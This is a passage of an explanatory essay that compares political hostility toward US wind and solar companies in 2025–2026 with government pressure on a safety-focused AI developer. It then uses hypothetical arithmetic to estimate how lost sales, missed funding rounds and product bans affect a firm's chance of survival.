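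The study's main limitation here is that its climate-responsible companies mostly don't sell renewable energy. They included Intel, HP and Xcel Energy, a utility with very high emissions. Research on renewable-energy shares, published by IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University in Sweden, found that Trump's election hurt them and Biden's helped them. The pattern repeated in 2024, when solar and wind shares fell sharply the morning after Trump's second victory, as Sonnenfeldt (2026) recalls in *How Trump unwittingly boosted green energy*.

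The difference makes sense if investors distinguish between companies that need helpful policy to sell their products and companies that are just ready for stricter rules. Anthropic is closer to the second kind, because its customers buy Claude for programming and office work whether or not AI safety laws exist. A patient investor might even value it more if a hostile president seemed likely to provoke stronger AI laws later. This is speculation, since Anthropic had no public share price during the worst of the hostility. That investor would also risk those laws being reversed, as happened to much of Biden's climate program when Trump returned and Congress repealed it.

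### The 2025 tax law and the boom that followed

In July 2025 Trump signed a law that ended the main tax credits for wind and solar power early. Projects could still qualify if they started construction by July 4, 2026, or began operating by the end of 2027. Battery storage kept its credit into the 2030s.

A year later, Canary Media's *Trump's ‘big, beautiful’ law was supposed to kill clean energy* found that renewables had adapted. Developers added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds to the US grid in 2025, the most since 2002. Gongloff calculates in *Trump is aiding a golden age for renewable energy* (2026) that solar and batteries made up 80% of that capacity. At the start of 2026, developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts that year, including 43.4 gigawatts of solar, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. They had finished 25.3 of the 86 gigawatts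 by the end of May. In November, BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) still expected record clean-power additions.

The main reason is that Americans needed more electricity, partly because of AI, so AI developers and their cloud suppliers are helping to keep another politically exposed industry in business. Demand had been almost flat in the 2010s but grew by 2% in 2025, and demand from data centers grew by 18%, according to BCSE, a clean-energy trade group. Companies signed contracts that year for a record 29.5 gigawatts of zero-carbon power, although a growing share went to nuclear, hydropower and geothermal plants.

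Sonnenfeldt concludes that economics has become a force "that politics can only slow, not reverse". The Financial Times editorial board was just as confident in *ترامب خسر معركة الطاقة الخضراء* ("Trump has lost the green energy battle", 2026). Both may be right about solar, but it is too early to be sure. The new law set deadlines, and in 2012 a deadline produced a record year followed by a collapse. Developers are probably building some projects in 2026 and 2027 that they would otherwise have built later. The real test will come in 2028, when far fewer new projects will have a credit.

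The boom also had support in Republican states. Texas accounted for 53% of the battery capacity planned for 2026, according to *Solar and storage to drive 86 GW US capacity surge in 2026* (ESS News, 2026). First Solar, the largest American panel maker, has factories in Alabama, Louisiana and Ohio, and Trump's tariffs on Chinese panels protect it from competitors. Republican politicians in those states therefore have jobs and investment to defend.

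Clean-energy share prices moved in the opposite direction from what party politics would predict. *Clean Energy ETFs Are Up Over 25 Percent in 2026* (Seetoo, 2026) reports that ICLN, a large global clean-energy fund, lost about 45% from 2022 to 2024. Biden was president throughout and had signed the largest climate spending law in US history, but interest rates were rising, which hurts companies that must borrow to build. By mid-June 2026, well into Trump's second term, the fund was up around 27% for the year. *ICLN's 45% YTD Surge Marks a Regime Shift* (Smith, 2026) had put the gain at 45% less than two weeks earlier, compared with 11% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The two figures for ICLN are hard to reconcile, but clean energy was ahead of the wider market on either one. In July, *Riding the Green Wave* (Schloesser, 2026) reported that several clean-energy funds were still beating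 broad benchmarks.

Two well-known rooftop solar companies went bankrupt before Trump signed the tax law in July 2025. SunPower filed in August 2024, under Biden, and Sunnova filed in June 2025. Both had borrowed heavily, and high interest rates hurt them. Politics may have frightened Sunnova's lenders, since Congress was already debating the credits when it filed, but it can't explain SunPower's bankruptcy ten months earlier.

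### Offshore wind and the need for permission

Offshore wind developers lease federal waters and need several federal permits, so officials can stop a project regardless of what its customers want. On his first day back in office, Trump froze new federal approvals for wind power. A group of states sued and won, and the Interior Department dropped its appeal in June 2026, almost 17 months after the freeze began (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*).

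The department also halted projects that already had permits. In April 2025 it stopped work on Empire Wind, off New York, for about a month. In August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete, and a judge let work resume a month later. In December it suspended five projects at once on national security grounds, saying that turbines can interfere with military radar. Such interference is a real problem, but Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that federal courts rejected the argument and that some judges suggested the government was not making it in good faith.

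Onshore wind farms are often on private land, but the Pentagon reviews whether they would affect military readiness. Clean-energy groups complained that it had held up projects across the country for a year. In August 2026, a federal judge in Oregon ordered the department to finish its reviews (Tamborrino, 2026, *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*). The judge thought the department had probably missed its legal deadlines, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*. The Pentagon can still object to individual projects, though.

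The industry lost a case the following week, when a court let officials review construction permits they had issued to New Jersey's Atlantic Shores project under Biden (Zhang 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*). The administration also wanted to redo its approval of a project off Rhode Island. A senator from that state, who was helping to write a bipartisan bill on energy permits, had warned that more moves against wind and solar could derail it (Law360, *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo*). Hostility towards wind and solar could therefore deprive the administration of a law that other energy companies want.

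| Technology | Need for federal permission | Main federal measure, 2025–2026 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind | A lease and several permits | Freeze on approvals, stop-work orders, reopened permits | Courts let halted projects resume, but older permits remain open to review |
| Onshore wind | A military review, often on private land | Stalled reviews, early end to tax credits | 11.8 gigawatts of wind planned, including some offshore |
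| Solar | Usually little on private land | Early end to tax credits | 43.4 gigawatts planned, up from 27.2 added in 2025 |
| Battery storage | Usually little on private land | Credit mostly kept | 24 gigawatts planned, up from 15 added in 2025 |

Technologies that needed more federal permission had more trouble. But offshore wind also costs more than solar and takes much longer to build, so the table overstates the effect of politics. The Danish developer Ørsted cancelled two large New Jersey projects in 2023 because of rising costs, interest rates and supply delays, even though the Biden administration supported offshore wind. A project with thin margins can't easily pay for idle ships and crews during a legal dispute with the government, while a cheaper one might survive the same delay.

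### Which lessons apply to AI developers

Several parts of the energy record seem to apply to a safety-focused developer:

- Strong demand protects a company better than a friendly president does. Solar grew under Trump, and Solyndra failed under Obama.
- A hostile government does the most damage where a company needs its permission. The export controls of June 2026 resembled a stop-work order, except that one letter covered every customer in the world.
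- Courts can restart work that officials stopped unlawfully, but they usually leave officials free to reopen the decision by proper means.
- A whole industry can thrive while individual companies fail, so growth in AI spending is poor evidence that any particular developer is safe.

The comparison also fails because AI developers didn't rely on subsidies to grow, and government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Congress therefore can't cause a slump like the one in 2013 by letting a tax credit expire.

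Delay is also more harmful to AI developers than to wind companies. Uncertainty may have led wind companies to wait, but their sites were still windy a year later, and they went back to many of them once the credit returned. If an AI developer can't sell a model for a year, the model will be out of date by the time it can.

Trump's measures against wind power affected the whole industry, so one wind company rarely gained when another lost. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic alone, and OpenAI took its place within hours. Customers may therefore be able to replace an AI developer that has fallen out of favor much more easily than a utility could replace all its wind power.

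The energy record also can't show whether an AI developer will keep its safety commitments. A solar company that survives a hostile government still provides a public benefit, because its product is clean electricity. An AI developer can survive by giving up the restrictions that made it different, and its sales might be just as strong.

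## Estimating the effect on survival with a worked example

The wind and solar record shows that political hostility can hurt a company in several ways at once, but it doesn't show how much each one adds to an AI developer's chance of failing. Simple arithmetic can show which losses matter most to which kind of firm. The two firms below and their figures are hypothetical, so the results are not odds for any real developer.

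### The survival formula

A firm's failure rate, *h*, is the chance that it fails during a year if it was still alive at the start. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of surviving *T* years is:

survival = (1 − h)^T

A firm with an annual failure rate of 5% has a 95% chance of surviving each year, so its chance of surviving four years is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If a hostile government raises the annual failure rate to 15%, the chance of surviving four years falls to about 52%.

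The hostility may not last four years. If a court ruling or a settlement brings the rate back to 5% after one bad year, the firm has a 73% chance of surviving all four years. If the rate returns to 5% after two bad years, the chance is 65%.

Survival here means only staying in business. If the 15% rate applies only while the firm keeps a usage restriction that officials dislike, dropping the restriction would raise its chance of being in business after four years from 52% to 81%. But its chance of being in business with the restriction in place would fall from 52% to zero.

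### Checking the rates against published figures

Nobody publishes failure rates for safety-focused developers, so the closest comparison is the failure rate of American companies in general. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) puts first-year survival for new businesses with employees at 77.9% in 2025. Axios (2025) found that 51.6% of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed businesses that opened in 2013 for ten years, with separate figures for the information sector, which includes software. Sherwood News (2025) reports that about a third of firms founded since 1994 lasted ten years and roughly a fifth lasted twenty.

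The closest comparison group is venture-backed companies. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) covers 157,669 of them in the United States. It estimates that 6.2% a year reach an exit, meaning a stock market listing, a sale or a shutdown, and that 69% of exits are worth nothing. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of about 4.3% a year.

| Group | Source | Published figure | Failure rate per year |
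|---|---|---|---|
| New employers, first year | Fairlie | 77.9% survive | 22% |
| Information businesses, first four years | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 49.5% survive | 16% |
| All businesses, first five years | Axios | 51.6% survive | 12% |
| Firms between their 10th and 20th years | Sherwood News | A third of the original firms shrinks to a fifth | 5% |
| Venture-backed companies | Azevedo and colleagues | 6.2% exit, 69% of them for nothing | 4.3% |

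A rate of 5% is therefore reasonable for an established firm or a typical venture-backed one. Azevedo and colleagues warn, however, that successful companies are more likely to appear in their data, so the true rate is probably higher. A rate of 15% is normal for a young information business. The example assumes that hostility makes an established developer as likely to fail as a new one, and no published figure shows whether it does.

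The constant rate is also a simplification. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics data, about 20% of businesses closed in their first year, 13% of the remainder in their second, and 8% of those still open in their tenth. Failures also tend to cluster. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (Pijpers and Diemer, 2026) found that Dutch bankruptcies between 2009 and 2024 came in bursts separated by quiet periods. A few years without failures among AI developers could be such a quiet period.

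### Two firms that lose the same customers

Suppose two developers fall out with the government. Each loses all its federal revenue and half its revenue from defense contractors.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $40 billion | $200 million |
| Share from federal agencies | 1% | 40% |
| Share from defense contractors | 10% | 20% |
| Federal revenue lost | $400 million | $80 million |
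| Contractor revenue lost | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Total lost | $2.4 billion (6%) | $100 million (50%) |
| Yearly costs | $50 billion | $400 million |
| Cash in hand | $80 billion | $300 million |
| How long the cash lasts before the dispute | 8 years | 18 months |
| How long it lasts afterwards | about 6.5 years | 12 months |

Before the dispute, Firm B spends $200 million a year more than it earns, so its $300 million in cash lasts 18 months. Afterwards the gap is $300 million a year, and the same cash lasts a year. Firm A loses 24 times as much from the dispute as Firm B but is in much less danger. Five sixths of Firm A's loss comes from contractors, so how widely officials apply a ban matters more to it than its own federal contracts.

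These results assume that costs don't fall when sales do and that sales don't otherwise change. The first assumption is pessimistic but not absurd, because much of a developer's spending goes to research and future models. If each firm saved 20 cents for every dollar of lost sales, Firm B would have about 13 months instead of 12.

Without new sales, Firm A would have to cut its costs by a quarter to stop losing money. Firm B would have to cut its costs by three quarters, which would leave it with little or no research. To close the gap through growth instead, Firm A would have to increase its remaining sales by a third, and Firm B would have to quadruple its remaining sales.

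### Adding a missed funding round and a product ban

Now suppose that Firm A had been about to raise $20 billion and Firm B $300 million, and that hostility could make investors withdraw. Officials could also order all of a firm's products off the market for a month. The table shows the effects of these setbacks separately and then together. In every row without a missed funding round, the firm receives the new money.

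| Setback | Firm A's cash lasts | Firm B's cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 36 months |
| Lost federal and contractor sales | 8.1 years | 24 months |
| Missed funding round | 8 years | 18 months |
| Month-long ban, and every customer returns | 9.7 years | 35 months |
| Month-long ban, and 10% of sales never return | 6.9 years | 32 months |
| Lost sales, missed round, and a ban that loses 10% of remaining sales for good | 4.8 years | 11 months |

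The missed round hurts Firm B most because it halves the money the firm has to operate on. The ban has little effect on Firm B, since the firm's sales are only about $17 million a month.

The biggest risk to Firm A is that private customers leave during a ban and don't come back. The month of the ban costs the firm $3.3 billion, more than a year of lost federal and contractor sales, but its cash runs out only four months sooner. Permanently losing a tenth of its sales would make the cash run out about three years sooner.

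These rankings depend on the inputs. For Firm A, the ban is the worst of the three setbacks only if more than about 5% of sales never return. For Firm B, the missed funding round is the worst only if it would have raised more than $150 million. Below that, the lost sales do more damage.

### From months of cash to a chance of survival

Suppose Firm B tries to raise another $300 million each time its money runs out, and closes if it fails. Before the dispute, it must raise money in months 18 and 36 to get through four years. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the firm's chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

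After losing half its sales, firm B must raise money in months 12, 24 and 36. Even if investors are as willing as before, the extra round lowers its chance of survival to 73%. If investors become more reluctant and the chance of failing to raise each round doubles to 20%, survival drops to 51%, so most of the fall comes from their reluctance. These results are almost the same as those for yearly failure rates of 5% and 15%, which suggests that a rise from 5% to 15% is at least possible for a firm like B.

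*Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) offers some support for the 10% and 20%. It fits a model to the funding histories of 11,030 US start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2005 and 2015. In the model, about 20% of early-stage companies with viable projects fail while looking for money, compared with about 10% of later-stage ones. The model does not include politics, so the example assumes that a hostile government would raise Firm B's risk of failure to that of an early-stage company.

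Parry also estimates that an average start-up can last about 19 months after its money runs out, so missing a funding round may be less likely to close a company than the example assumes. A developer with large computing bills would probably have less time.

### What one surviving company can't settle

Anthropic resembles Firm A, with the further advantage that it has been taking in more cash than it spends. Its survival in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about Firm B, and not very strong evidence about other firms like A.

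Suppose someone thinks hostility is equally likely to leave a developer's annual failure rate at 5% or raise it to 15%. They then watch one developer survive a hostile year. The chance of survival was 95% under the lower rate and 85% under the higher one, so their confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to about 53%. To rule out the 15% rate at the usual 5% significance level, they would need to see 19 such years without a failure, for example 19 developers for one year each. They would need more if failures come in bursts, because firms facing the same government and investors don't fail independently.

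The effect also depends on the developer's age. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard drives, notes that a record starting partway through a drive's life can't show how likely the drive was to fail earlier. The same limit applies to companies. Anthropic was almost five years old when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, so its experience can't show what the same treatment would do to a developer in its first year.

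The dispute also took place during a boom. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, reports in *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) that AI companies received 86% of the money invested in US start-ups in the first half of 2026 but accounted for only 14.4% of the closures it handled in that period. Much of that money went to a few companies. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of the total (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*), and Anthropic's February and May rounds together equaled nearly a quarter of the total. A less popular developer would have been competing for what was left. Few older start-ups were being sold or going public, so investors were also getting little money back from them (Garfinkle, 2026, *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*).

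The effect of political hostility can be hard to see in a boom. Suppose hostility triples a firm's normal annual failure rate. In a boom, when the normal rate is 2%, four-year survival falls from 92% to 78%. In a slump, when it is 15%, survival falls from 52% to 9%. If hostility instead added a fixed amount to the failure rate, its effect would differ much less between boom and slump. Nobody can tell from 2026 alone which assumption is right.

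Failures also take time to appear. SimpleClosure's clients typically closed 2.28 years after they last raised money, so many start-ups that raised their last round in early 2026 would not close until 2028. Azevedo and colleagues count a company as shut down if it has gone five years without funding, even without confirmation that it closed. Under that rule, a developer that quietly stopped work after a round in 2026 might not be counted as shut down until 2031.

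Some failures are never recorded. Carta's *Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024* counts only companies that gave going out of business as their reason for leaving its platform, and Carta thinks it very likely misses some closures. Pijpers and Diemer note that struggling firms may merge with another firm or close without declaring bankruptcy. In AI, a larger company may also buy a start-up mainly to hire its staff. SimpleClosure cites 322 such deals in 2025, up from 181 the year before. A safety-focused developer that ended this way would have lost its independence and perhaps its commitments, but might not be recorded as a failure.

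Developers that never start are even harder to count, and leaving them out can make a hostile climate look harmless. Suppose that in a friendly climate 20 safety-focused developers start and 4 fail in their first year, a failure rate of 20%. In a hostile climate, investors refuse to back the 10 weakest, so only 10 start and 1 fails. The recorded failure rate is half as high, at 10%, but only 9 developers are still operating after the first year, compared with 16 in the friendly climate.
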